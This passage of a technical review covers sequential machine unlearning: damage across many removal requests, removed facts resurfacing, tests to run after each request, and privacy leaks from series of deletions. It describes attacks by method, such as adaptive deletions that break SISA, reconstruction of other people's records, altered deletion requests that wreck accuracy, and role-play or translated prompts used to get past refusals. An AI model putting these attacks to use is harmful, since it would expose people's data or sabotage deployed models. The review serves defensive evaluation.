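DELETE's problem was still small after five requests, so the four-request test by Hoang and colleagues can't show how their method would perform over 20. Damage also came late on FIT's benchmark, where gradient ascent took about 25 requests to start ruining one of the models. But the number of requests alone doesn't determine the damage, since DISCERN lost very little over the same 20 requests as DELETE.

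**Type of model.** The same experiment isolates the effect of the network, because the dataset, methods and number of requests stayed the same. DISCERN was stable on both transformers but not on either convolutional network. However, random labelling lost more on Swin-T, a transformer, than on EfficientNetV2-S, a convolutional network, and Hoang and colleagues also had good results with a convolutional network. The outcome therefore depends on the combination of network and method.

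Removing a whole class from ViT-B/16 means lowering accuracy on it from about 85% to zero. Removing random pictures takes a much smaller change, since Hoang and colleagues' retrained network still classified about 90% of them correctly. This probably explains part of the difference between the two studies, but they also used different methods, networks and series lengths. To isolate the effect, someone would need to remove both kinds of data from the same network with the same method.

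NPO lost most of its utility even with retained data, so having such data doesn't guarantee stability. Hoang and colleagues and DISCERN show that stability doesn't always require retained data, although both rely on summaries saved beforehand. Radić and colleagues prove that without retained data or such summaries, even one removal can't always combine a strong guarantee with useful accuracy. Retained data also let the operator check for damage. With a few hundred retained pictures, an operator using DELETE would have noticed the network failing and could have retrained it.

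Wuerkaixi and colleagues tested whether the similarity between requests affects the damage by alternating between removing news articles and Harry Potter books. Removing a book after a set of news articles did less damage than removing it after another book. When the requests returned to news, utility fell sharply for the methods they compared with ALKN. These results support their explanation that related requests interfere with each other, but the comparison is imperfect because the model had been through different earlier removals in each case.

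**Stopping rules.** A group that the model has already partly forgotten needs fewer updates, so partial forgetting could help if training stops as soon as the model has forgotten enough. With a fixed number of updates, it leads to overshooting. This difference might reconcile Jang and colleagues' result with cascading degradation, but none of these experiments changes only the stopping rule. It also can't be the whole explanation, because DELETE ruined the network even though training stopped at chance accuracy, and Wuerkaixi and colleagues found extra damage after matching how much the models forgot.

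Their comparison with fresh copies does isolate the effect of the starting model. Removing the same groups of authors did more damage when the model had already been through other removals. One way to avoid this is to return to the original weights at every request. *Machine Unlearning for Streaming Forgetting* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called SAFE. It stores the average gradient of the training data, subtracts the contribution of each deleted record and takes one step from the original weights, with an additional term for forgetting everything deleted so far. An error in one edited model therefore can't carry over into the next.

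Shen and colleagues prove that the total excess error over T requests is at most a constant times √T + V, where V measures how much the ideal model changes over those requests. If the ideal model hardly changes, the average excess error per request shrinks as requests accumulate. However, the operator has to keep the original model, which is still influenced by all the data that was supposed to be removed. If that model contains personal data, keeping it may defeat the purpose of a privacy request.

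## Whether removed material stays removed, and how to check

A model can stay accurate on retained data through a long series of removals and still regain something that an early request removed. *CATA* (2026) describes a classifier whose accuracy on each class drops sharply when a request removes that class, then partly recovers by the end of the series. This is a serious failure for a privacy request, because someone whose data the operator has deleted has no reason to ask again.

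### How a later request can undo an earlier one

An edit can stop a model from giving an answer without erasing what the model uses to produce it. Suppose a face-recognition network scores each person it was trained to recognize and picks the highest score. After a request to remove Ana, her photograph scores 6.0 for Ana, 6.5 for Beth and 4.0 for Carla. The network outputs "Beth", so the removal seems to have worked. If a later removal of Beth lowers her score for the same photograph to 2.0, the network outputs "Ana" again.

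Similar evidence exists for other kinds of model. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) describes the facts in a language model as linked, so that a persuasive prompt about neighbouring facts can bring back a removed one. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) reports that an image generator edited with ESD, a method for removing concepts, could quickly recover a removed concept.

Training on retained data is a particular risk because many editing methods do it at every request. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) examines why harmless further training can restore removed text. Examples in the same sentence format as the removed text but with different names brought it back, while examples about the same names in another format did not. If a model has learned to refuse "Where was Ana Ruiz born?", training it to answer "Where was Ben Okafor born?" may therefore weaken the refusal. Retained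 sets often contain such questions because developers tend to draw the retained and forget sets from the same collection.

Earlier removals can also come undone without any retained data. In *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal*, Park, Shin and Woo (2026) removed three classes at each of three requests from a network trained on CIFAR-100 and from another trained on the faces of 100 people. The table gives accuracy on the first three classes just after their removal and again after the second request.

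| Method | CIFAR-100, after request 1 | CIFAR-100, after request 2 | Faces, after request 1 | Faces, after request 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.3% | 68.8% | 36.3% | 92.4% |
| SALUN | 1.3% | 16.1% | 0.7% | 37.8% |
| SCRUB | 1.3% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| SAFER | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gradient ascent uses only the forget set, yet it had the largest recovery of removed material. Park and colleagues explain that later updates move the boundaries between classes, which can put pictures from a removed class back on the side they were on before removal.

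SALUN trains on random wrong labels and changes only the weights that matter most for the forget set. After the second request, the face recognition network it was applied to recognised 0.7% of the pictures of the newly removed people but 37.8% of the pictures of people removed earlier. An operator who tested only the latest forget set would have concluded that the method worked almost perfectly.

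### Widening the margin

Park and colleagues propose SAFER, a method designed to leave each removed picture far from its old class. They measure this distance with a margin, the score for the picture's original class minus the highest score for any other class. In the example above, Ana's margin after her removal was 6.0 − 6.5 = −0.5. A small later change could reverse that, so a margin of −8 would be much safer.

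At each request, SAFER trains the network to spread its predictions for the removed pictures over the retained classes in random proportions. Every removed class, including those from earlier requests, gets a target of zero, so a new removal doesn't push pictures towards a class the network has already forgotten. SAFER also trains on the retained data to keep pictures of the same class close together in the network's features and different classes apart.

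On CIFAR-100, SAFER's accuracy on retained classes was 77.3% after the third request, compared with 77.2% for a retrained network. SAFER was also scored on how closely its accuracy matched a retrained network's across the test sets, with 1 meaning a match on every set. It scored 0.998 after three requests, but only 0.394 without the part that controls the margin.

SAFER did less well in a test where the classes were age groups rather than the people being removed. The network predicted the age group of people in photographs, and each request removed 20 people. A network retrained without them could still predict many of their age groups, so the right target was the retrained network's accuracy, not zero. After the third request, the retrained network correctly classified 67% of the pictures of people removed earlier, while SAFER's network correctly classified 79%. SAFER's network scored only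 68% on ordinary test pictures, which suggests that it still benefited somewhat from training on the removed ones. In a longer run of five requests, its overall gap from retraining did not keep growing.

### What to test after each request

A fuller check covers four kinds of material after every request:

- **The new forget set.** This shows whether the latest removal worked.
- **Every previously forgotten set.** The operator should look at each set separately. If one of 20 sets goes from 0% to 80%, the average rises by only four percentage points.
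- **Retained knowledge close to the targets.** After removing one author, for example, the operator can ask about another author who writes in the same genre. Damage usually appears here first.
- **General ability.** A model that produces only nonsense will pass any test of forgetting.

Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues tested DISCERN with a score, H, that only partly measures whether removed material stays removed. H is an average over the removed classes, so it can hide the return of a single class.

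Three further tests check for material that ordinary questions miss. The first rephrases the questions, because an edit may have blocked only the wording used in training.

The second check is membership inference, in which a tester tries to guess from a model's outputs whether an item was in its training data. The right result depends on the task. When whole classes were removed, the attack used by Park and colleagues classified 100% of the removed pictures as absent from a retrained network's training data. In the age-group test, it classified only about 60% as absent, although none had been in the data. SAFER's results were close to the retrained network's in both cases.

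The third check is to train a copy of the model briefly on harmless data, repeat the questions and then discard the copy. *Memory Self-Regeneration* treats rapid recovery as a sign that the removal was unreliable, and FIT reports similar tests. The extra data shouldn't contain the removed answers, since any model could learn them from it. Ordinary retained data is a good choice, because handling the next request may involve training the model on the same kind of material.

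Testing every forget set so far after each of 100 requests takes 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 tests. To save time, an operator could test a random sample of the earlier sets after each request and run the full check less often.

The operator also needs test questions, and keeping questions about a deleted person raises the same privacy problem as FIT's records of earlier requests. The operator could instead include made-up people in the original training data, remove them in the same series as the real requests, and keep testing the model on them. This would show how well the method's removals last in general, but not whether a particular real person's data has come back.

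### A hundred requests in a row

Most tests of whether removed material resurfaces involve only a few requests. In *ICU-Bench*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026) ran 100 requests on multimodal models, which take both images and text. They created 1,000 fictional people, half with a medical report and half with an employment contract. They trained two models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on images of the complete documents, then removed seven people at each request.

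There are 16 questions about each person. Some come with the complete document, some with a copy that hides the relevant details, and some with no image. A model can read a salary from a complete contract even if it has forgotten the person. If it still picks the right salary when the document doesn't show it, it has probably retained that salary from training.

To measure resurfacing, Wang and colleagues calculate accuracy on all the earlier deletions after every tenth request, using the documents with hidden details. If Aᵦ is the accuracy at checkpoint b, the rebound is

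max(0, Aᵦ − Aᵦ₋₁),

and they average this over the checkpoints. Suppose accuracy goes from 30% to 36%, then to 28% and then to 31%. The rebounds are 6, 0 and 3, so the average is 3 percentage points, although accuracy ended only one point higher than it began.

The table gives the average rebound, in percentage points, and a score from 0 to 2 for how fluent the answers about deleted people were.

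| Method | Rebound, 50 requests | Rebound, 100 requests | Fluency, 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMUnlearner | 1.95 | 5.45 | 1.80 |
| KL-Min | 0.87 | 2.61 | 0.37 |
| Gradient ascent with retained data | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| MANU | Not available | 0.34 | 0.45 |

MMUnlearner, a method designed for multimodal models, kept the models' answers fluent but had the largest rebound. MANU, which suppresses neurons linked to the deleted material, had a small rebound because it ruined the model. After 100 requests, one of the two models edited with MANU correctly answered 22% of the image questions about deleted people and only 25% of those about retained people. Plain gradient ascent and NPO damaged the models too much to give reliable results over a long series of requests.

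Wang and colleagues conclude that making a model forget the current target is generally easier than keeping earlier targets forgotten. The rebound figures support this for MMUnlearner and KL-Min, but a model that never forgot anything would also have no rebound, so the measure is useful only alongside the accuracy itself. The set of earlier deletions also grows at each checkpoint, so accuracy on it can rise because the newly added people were harder to forget, even if accuracy on people from older requests hasn't risen. When the researchers tracked the first seven people separately, accuracy on them did rise again at some checkpoints after falling, so at least part of the effect is real.

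*Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* seems to contradict this. It found that later requests only mildly affected earlier removals, whichever method the researchers used. The two papers share four authors, the same two base models and several unlearning methods, but the tests were quite different.

| | ICU-Bench | Null-space study |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 5 |
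| People removed per request | 7 | 15 |
| What the model should forget | Private details, with or without an image | What it knows from a person's picture, but not from text |
| Measure of resurfacing | Average rise in accuracy between checkpoints | Average accuracy on all deletions so far |

The number of requests in each series could explain much of the disagreement. ICU-Bench first measures rebound by comparing the model after 20 requests with the model after ten, so the null-space series ended before ICU-Bench's measurements began. The average rebound for MMUnlearner and KL-Min was also about three times as large over 100 requests as over 50.

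In the null-space study, some methods also removed so little that hardly anything could come back. In a single removal from one of the models, gradient ascent and NPO each reduced accuracy on the deleted people's pictures only from 45.8% to 43.2%. The paper's own method reduced it to 29.6%. It changes only the part of the model that processes images, and only in directions that retained pictures rarely use. It keeps the same directions for every request, which protects the retained pictures but does nothing specific to protect earlier deletions. It was not tested on ICU-Bench, so its good results over five requests don't show how well it would work over 100.

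### Asking for the same fact in different ways

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, built a set of tests called SUITE around facts that language models already knew. It covers four topics: the Challenger space shuttle disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Each topic has 25 facts, and SUITE asks for each fact in three ways:

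- A direct question names the topic, such as how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart.
- A reverse question gives the answer and asks for the topic, such as which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds.
- An indirect question leaves out the name and refers to the disaster of January 1986.

Each question has 15 variants, and a fact counts as forgotten only if none of them reveals it. In one test, the researchers removed the Challenger facts using only direct questions. With RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal response to the forget set, direct questions revealed 4% of the facts afterward. Adding indirect questions raised this to 80%, and reverse questions revealed all of them. For NPO, the figures were 16%, 28% and 92%.

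SUITE also tests knowledge at increasing distances from the target. The closest questions are about other flights of the same shuttle, and more distant ones are about other accidents and space missions. Some questions share only a word with the topic, such as one about the depth of Challenger Deep, the deepest part of the ocean.

The paper's own method, JensUn++, trains the model to refuse questions about the removed topic. Half the time, the training example includes the beginning of the correct answer, so the model also learns to stop partway through an answer and refuse. Without these partial answers, 48% of the Challenger facts remained available, compared with none for the full method. JensUn++ also trains the model to keep its original predictions on retained questions, and pairs each forget question with a retained one in the same format. This pairing should make it harder for the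 model to refuse based on format alone.

The researchers removed the four topics from three language models, either one at a time or all at once. They then trained the models from the all-at-once removal on the retained questions for ten more passes. The table gives the share of facts that at least one question could reveal, averaged over the four topics, for JensUn++ and JensUn, the earlier method it builds on.

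| Model | Method | One after another | All together | All together, then further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | JensUn++ | 3% | 8% | 11% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | JensUn | 14% | 8% | 18% |
| Ministral-3-3B | JensUn++ | 3% | 0% | 23% |
| Ministral-3-3B | JensUn | 4% | 20% | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | JensUn++ | 3% | 10% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | JensUn | 2% | 4% | 20% |

In the series, JensUn++ clearly outperformed JensUn only on Llama (3% against 14%), where 95% of the facts were available before any removal. The two methods were almost equal on Ministral, and JensUn did slightly better on Qwen. However, about three quarters or more of JensUn's responses to forget questions were gibberish on all three models, compared with none for JensUn++.

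The 3% on Llama is "worst case" because it uses the most revealing question for each fact, but it is still an average over topics. By the end of the series, none of the facts from the first three topics were still available after JensUn++, but 12% (three of 25) of those about Britney Spears's conservatorship, the last topic, were. Those three facts account for the whole 3% average. JensUn++ failed to remove them in the first place, since they can't have resurfaced when no request came after theirs.

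JensUn had the opposite problem on Llama. By the end, 24% of the facts from each of the first two topics were available, but only 4% from each of the last two. In a separate run that removed only the Challenger facts, JensUn left none of them available. So later requests probably brought back some of the Challenger facts, although the separate run also used fewer passes over the data.

The further-training results for JensUn++ itself are less reassuring. After the joint removal on Ministral, no question in SUITE revealed any of the facts, and neither did questions in French and Spanish, role-play or other attempts to get round the refusals. Yet training on retained questions alone made 23% of the facts available. The edit had therefore left something in the weights that even a large set of questions could not detect. Peleg and colleagues also used JensUn++ to remove only the Challenger topic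 from Llama, and further training then raised the share of available facts from zero to 16%. They report no such test after the four successive removals, so it is unclear how much further training would recover after a series.

JensUn++ also reduced the models' knowledge of the closest retained material. On Llama, accuracy on questions about this material fell from 44% to 39% over the series with JensUn++, and to 25% with JensUn. On Ministral, it fell from 39% to 29% with JensUn++.

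### Why passing these tests is not enough

A model can pass every test above and still differ from a retrained one. Park and colleagues could compare the two directly because their networks were small. For the facts in SUITE, the same comparison would require training a language model from scratch without any text about the four topics, which nobody is likely to pay for just to check a removal. A certified bound would cover earlier deletions without such a comparison, but existing proofs rarely apply to models of this kind.

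Without a retrained model, it is hard to know what score to aim for. ICU-Bench uses multiple-choice questions, so even a model that had never seen a deleted person's documents would get some answers right by guessing. Because the people are fictional, ICU-Bench could have trained a comparison model on only the retained documents, as FIT did with its own invented data. ICU-Bench compares the unlearning methods only with each other and with the original model, so a method's accuracy on deleted people doesn't show how much more it should have removed.

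If 23% of the removed facts become available after further training on retained questions, the model may have recovered some of them from related facts it was supposed to keep. A model retrained without the removed data might recover those too. The only way to distinguish them from facts that the edit failed to erase is to give the retrained model the same further training and compare the results.

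## What a series of deletions can reveal or break

Five people each give a number to an organisation that publishes the median, or middle value. The numbers are 2, 5, 7, 9 and 12, so the median is 7. The person who gave 9 then withdraws, leaving 2, 5, 7 and 12. The organisation uses the lower of the two middle values and publishes 5. This is exactly what it would have published without the 9, so the removal meets the retraining standard, but it also reveals the number of another person, who had made no request.

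Most definitions of unlearning treat matching a retrained model after each request as the ideal. Critics argue that a method can fail to match retraining when people decide what to delete after seeing the model, and that even a perfect match can expose deleted records or other people's data. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) use the median to challenge this ideal in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*.

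### When people choose deletions after seeing the model

Proofs about unlearning often assume that requests don't depend on the published models. But people may ask for deletion because a chatbot repeated their address, or because researchers showed that a model exposes people like them. In *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) found that such requests can break the guarantee of SISA, which splits records at random into shards and retrains only the affected shard's model.

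The published answers give clues about how the records were randomly split. If people use those clues to choose which records to delete, the split of the remaining records is no longer random, whereas full retraining would create a new random split.

Suppose 30 pairs of identical records are divided at random among three shards. Each shard's model can only look up records it was trained on, and the system gives an answer if at least two models agree on it. The system gets a pair right only when the two copies are in different shards, which happens for about two thirds of the pairs. If people then delete the 20 pairs that the system gets right, the other ten each have both copies in one shard, so the system gets every remaining record wrong. A system retrained on a fresh split would get about two thirds of them right, and its chance of getting all ten pairs wrong is (1/3)¹⁰, or about one in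 59,000. With more pairs, this chance shrinks towards zero, so no fixed ε could bound the difference.

Gupta and colleagues also tested SISA on real images, with the shards' models public. They guessed that each training picture belonged to the shard whose model was most confident of the correct label. They then deleted the pictures they had assigned to half of the shards and checked whether those shards' models had become less accurate than the others. After full retraining, this would happen in 50% of trials. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for six shards, with and without noise added during training.

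| Dataset | Targeted models worse, no noise | Targeted models worse, with noise | Accuracy after deletion, no noise | Accuracy after deletion, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89–95% | 49–60% | 50.7% | 45.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 82–90% | 48–59% | 84.9% | 81.0% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 85–92% | 49–61% | 97.3% | 91.3% |

On CIFAR-10 without noise, 30% of the guesses were right, compared with 17% by chance, which was enough to show that SISA no longer matched retraining. Keeping the shards' models secret doesn't solve the problem either. In another test, on handwritten 0s and 1s, the system published only its final answers, but deleting 200 correctly classified pictures still produced a detectable difference from retraining. These tests don't show that anyone could recover a deleted picture.

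Gupta and colleagues propose hiding the random split with differential privacy. The system adds noise to the models' votes before giving each answer, so that the answers reveal little about the split. Each answer uses part of a privacy budget, and when the budget runs out, the operator retrains everything with a new split. With a total ε of 0.5, a δ of one in a million and a privacy loss of 0.01 per answer, their formula allows only 22 answers before retraining. They acknowledge that their bounds won't be useful in most realistic settings. In the image tests, much less noise than the proof requires stopped the attack, but a better attack might still succeed.

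Some methods avoid this weakness because they use no randomness or draw it only after the request arrives. Subtracting a point from the stored sums of a fitted line uses no randomness, and certified methods for strongly convex loss functions add fresh noise to each corrected model.

### How other people's reactions can expose a deleted record

Chourasia and Shah (2023), in *Forget Unlearning*, argue that even perfectly matching retraining doesn't protect deleted records. Suppose an organisation publishes the sum of three records: −2, 2, and either −1 or 1. If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative number withdraws. Otherwise, everyone with a positive number does.

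| | Third record is −1 | Third record is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First published sum | −1 | 1 |
| Records withdrawn | −2 and −1 | 1 and 2 |
| New published sum | 2 | −2 |

The third person withdraws in both cases, but the new sum still reveals which number they gave, because that number affected who else left. An observer who knows how people tend to react can infer the number without seeing the first sum or the requests. This happens even though the organisation has matched retraining exactly and has no randomness to hide.

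Chourasia and Shah prove that this can happen in a long series too. With a suitable rule for choosing requests, an observer can identify the record deleted at the tenth request with more than 99% probability, using only the model published right after that deletion. The rule is a worst case, and real people's reactions would usually reveal much less.

They also object to secret stored models, such as the noise-free copy in one version of Descent-to-Delete, because these can carry traces of a deleted record into later models. Each later model might reveal little enough to satisfy the definition, yet someone who collects enough of them could eventually learn the whole record. This can happen even if nobody looks at the models before making a request.

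Chourasia and Shah therefore require three things:

- The operator keeps no hidden state that deleted records have influenced.
- The new model is hard to distinguish from some result that doesn't depend on the deleted record. This need not be a retrained model. A fixed, untrained model would qualify, although it would be useless.
- The models are differentially private for the records that remain, so that other people's reactions can't depend too much on any one record.

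Suppose a bounds the leakage about a deleted record when requests ignore the published models, and b bounds what each model reveals about a remaining record. If the people making requests can see p earlier models, the bound on leakage becomes

a + p × b.

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.05, the bound rises from 0.2 after two visible models to 1.1 after 20. This increase is one reason to publish new models less often.

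One method continues training from the last published model, adding noise at every step. This noise protects the remaining records and gradually hides the deleted ones. The drawback is that giving every record differential privacy reduces accuracy, a loss that certified removal was meant to avoid.

### How deletions can expose people who stay

Chourasia and Shah exclude observers who compare models from before and after a deletion, because those observers rely on information published before the request. Such comparisons can reveal the deleted data. If the organisation with five numbers publishes their total, the total falls from 35 to 26 when the owner of the 9 leaves, which reveals the deleted number. Cohen and colleagues accept this risk because that person can weigh it before asking for deletion, but they object to exposing the owner of the 5, who had no say in the request.

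They found a similar problem in k-means clustering, which sorts records into groups and publishes each group's average. Suppose one group contains 3, 4, 5 and 8, so its average is 5. An attacker deletes a record of their own from the other group, and that group's average moves enough that the 8 switches groups. The first group's average drops to 4. Its total has fallen from 4 × 5 = 20 to 3 × 4 = 12, so the attacker knows that an 8 has left. In simulations, attackers could often work out the group sizes from the averages, and they recovered several other people's records this way.

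An experiment on trained classifiers also provides evidence. Carlini and others removed the records most exposed to membership inference, and other records then became more exposed (cited in Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026, *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*).

A median reveals somebody's number even without deletions, so the leak could come from the choice of statistic. Cohen and colleagues proved that a task can be safe to carry out once but unsafe to repeat after deletions. A differentially private algorithm can solve their task on a fixed dataset. But if the operator solves it again after each deletion, as perfect retraining requires, an attacker who owns a few records can reconstruct almost all the others by deleting their own. The number of records the attacker needs can grow far more slowly than the dataset.

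The task was designed to show how a series of deletions can expose records. The dataset contains ordinary records and special markers. A fixed list of questions, such as how many ordinary records belong to a certain set, is divided into blocks. The task is to give approximate answers to one block, chosen by the number of markers. A single block reveals little, but the attacker owns the markers, and each batch of them the attacker deletes moves the task to the next block. Once the attacker has answers to the whole list, a known method can reconstruct the records from them.

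Real organisations are unlikely to publish answers this way. The privacy guarantee for solving the task once also uses a larger δ than usual, and with a standard δ the attacker would need to own more records. The theorem shows that matching retraining can't by itself guarantee privacy for people whose records remain, but it doesn't establish how much an ordinary neural network would reveal.

### A definition that protects those who stay

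Cohen and colleagues propose a definition they call "undeleted-safe". Suppose an attacker sees the first published result and every update after up to k deletions. The updates must reveal nothing about the remaining records that the attacker couldn't work out from the first result and the deleted values. Proving this requires a simulator that, given only those two things, can convincingly imitate the whole series of updates. In the median example, a simulator given only the first median, 7, and the deleted number, 9, couldn't determine that the next median should be 5, so the exact median doesn't meet the definition.

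Several existing methods pass:

- **Exact totals.** The operator subtracts the deleted value, so the new total follows from the old one.
- **Public bulletin boards.** Removing a message reveals nothing new about the others.
- **Noisy totals.** If the true total is 35 and the operator first publishes 37, subtracting the 9 gives 28. The error stays at 2 however many people leave, and the original noise still protects those who stay.
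- **Models built from a small set of sums.** Cao and Yang's method qualifies if the operator adds differentially private noise to the initial sums and then subtracts each deleted record's share.

Cohen and colleagues consider the definition of Chourasia and Shah too strict because it rules out bulletin boards and exact totals. Suppose Bob leaves a bulletin board if Alice's message mentions him, and Charlie leaves if it doesn't. After Alice deletes her message, the next departure reveals whether it mentioned Bob. Chourasia and Shah would count this as a failure to protect the deleted message, but Cohen and colleagues allow it because their definition protects only the people who remain.

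An unlearning algorithm can satisfy a definition that tests each release separately and still leak deleted data through two releases together. For example, it could first publish a random string of zeros and ones, then publish the same string combined with the deleted record. Each string looks random on its own, but anyone who compares the two can recover the record.

An operator who published a median once and ignored every deletion request would satisfy the new definition, because there would be no updates to learn from. The definition can therefore supplement a requirement to remove deleted data, but can't replace one. It is also hard to apply to ordinary neural networks, which have no short list of sums from which to subtract a record.

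### Requests that belong together

*Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees*, published in October 2026, still assumes that requests don't depend on released models, citing the problems found by Gupta and colleagues and by Chourasia and Shah. It also assumes that the operator withdraws each old model when publishing a new one, to prevent before-and-after comparisons.

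The certificate compares the new model with the one the same series of requests would have produced if the latest group of records had never been in the data. Because this comparison keeps all the other requests the same, it makes no sense if one employee's withdrawal persuades three colleagues to withdraw. Their requests wouldn't have happened without the first, so the operator has to treat all four withdrawals as one group.

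The researchers tested what happens when an operator ignores this rule. They created an artificial user with 16 copies of one mislabelled picture, then measured how well an attacker could tell whether that user had ever been in the training data. The certificate allowed a leakage score of 0.30. When the operator removed all 16 copies in one request, the score was 0.15. Splitting them into two, four and eight separately certified requests raised it to 0.36, 0.56 and 0.91. An ordinary user's score never exceeded 0.14, so the artificial user was close to a worst case. An operator can easily group the records of a single account, but may not know that several people decided to leave together.

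### Requests meant to damage the model

An attacker may also use removal requests to make a model worse. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearn and Burn*, tested a system that uses gradient ascent to remove the influence of images users submit. They submitted slightly altered images that had never been in the training data. Accuracy on new images fell from just under 90% to as little as 3.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet. Without access to the model's weights, they could still reduce accuracy to 8.5% and 1.3%.

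Checking whether each picture submitted for deletion resembled a training picture didn't reliably stop the attack. A strict check rejected genuine pictures that users had re-saved in a compressed format, while a looser one let the harmful alterations through. A better defence is to find the closest match in the training data and remove that instead of the submitted copy, but this requires the operator to have kept the training data.

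Removing even genuine records can harm a model if someone chooses them carefully. Among 3,000 randomly chosen sets of ten training pictures, removing the worst set with gradient ascent raised the error on retained pictures to 30.9%, compared with 3.8% for a normal set. Huang and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they tried the altered pictures only against methods based on gradient ascent. Retraining would prevent the attack with altered pictures, because those pictures were never in the dataset and so can't be removed from it.

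Retraining doesn't make a model immune to well-chosen deletions, however. Huang and colleagues found that, with exact unlearning, the choice of genuine records mattered more when the forget set was large. Cianfarani and Cohen started with 25,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and deleted 9,000 in batches of 1,000, retraining each time. Accuracy was 83.2% when they chose the pictures at random, and 81.6% when they ranked them at the start by estimated value to the model. When they re-estimated the values after each batch, accuracy fell to 62.7%. The approximate method SCRUB lost much less accuracy under the same strategy. The attacker in this test knew the whole training set and could delete more than a third of it, so the result is weak evidence of what a few hostile users could do.

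Deletion requests can do harm even when no one intends it. Cianfarani and Cohen give the example of a guild of romance novelists whose members vote to withdraw all their books from a model. A test that deletes randomly chosen data would underestimate the effect, because the guild's books are similar and there may be few others to replace them.

*Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes unlearning requests that distort a model's confidence without changing its predicted labels, which suggests that operators should monitor more than accuracy. A medical classifier, for example, could keep giving the same diagnoses but become far too sure of them. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025) finds that even simple attacks can significantly reduce accuracy. It suggests that ordinary users' requests, mixed in with hostile ones, could either add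 to the damage or help stabilise the model.

### Checking, batching and releasing less often

An operator can reduce these risks by confirming that the requester owns the record, and by removing its own stored copy rather than a file the requester uploads. It can also test each new model's accuracy and confidence before publishing it, and retrain if either has changed sharply. These checks don't stop an attacker who owns genuine records, and the operator may have no legal grounds to refuse a valid request just because it makes the model worse.

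Batching deletions gives observers fewer models to compare. If the owners of the 2 and the 9 leave the group of five together, the median stays at 7 and the 5 remains hidden. But if the owners of the 9 and the 12 leave together, the median becomes 5, as it did when only the 9 left. Batching also helps less if the attacker owns most of the records in a batch, because they can subtract the effect of their own records from the change.

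Publishing models less often gives people fewer chances to base requests on earlier versions, but it won't stop an attacker who already knows the whole training set. Cianfarani and Cohen prove that when the operator retrains after each request, such an attacker can carry out the best possible attack without any information from the intermediate models. Withdrawing old versions prevents newcomers from comparing them only if the operator controls all the copies, which is no longer true once others have downloaded the weights.

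Batching can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. In another of Cianfarani and Cohen's examples, a company lets the public test a model and request deletions before it releases the weights. Bob finds that the model doesn't repeat his personal information, so he makes no request. The company then processes everyone else's requests together and releases the final weights, but the updated model does repeat his information. If the company had kept the model on its own servers, Bob could still have requested a deletion.
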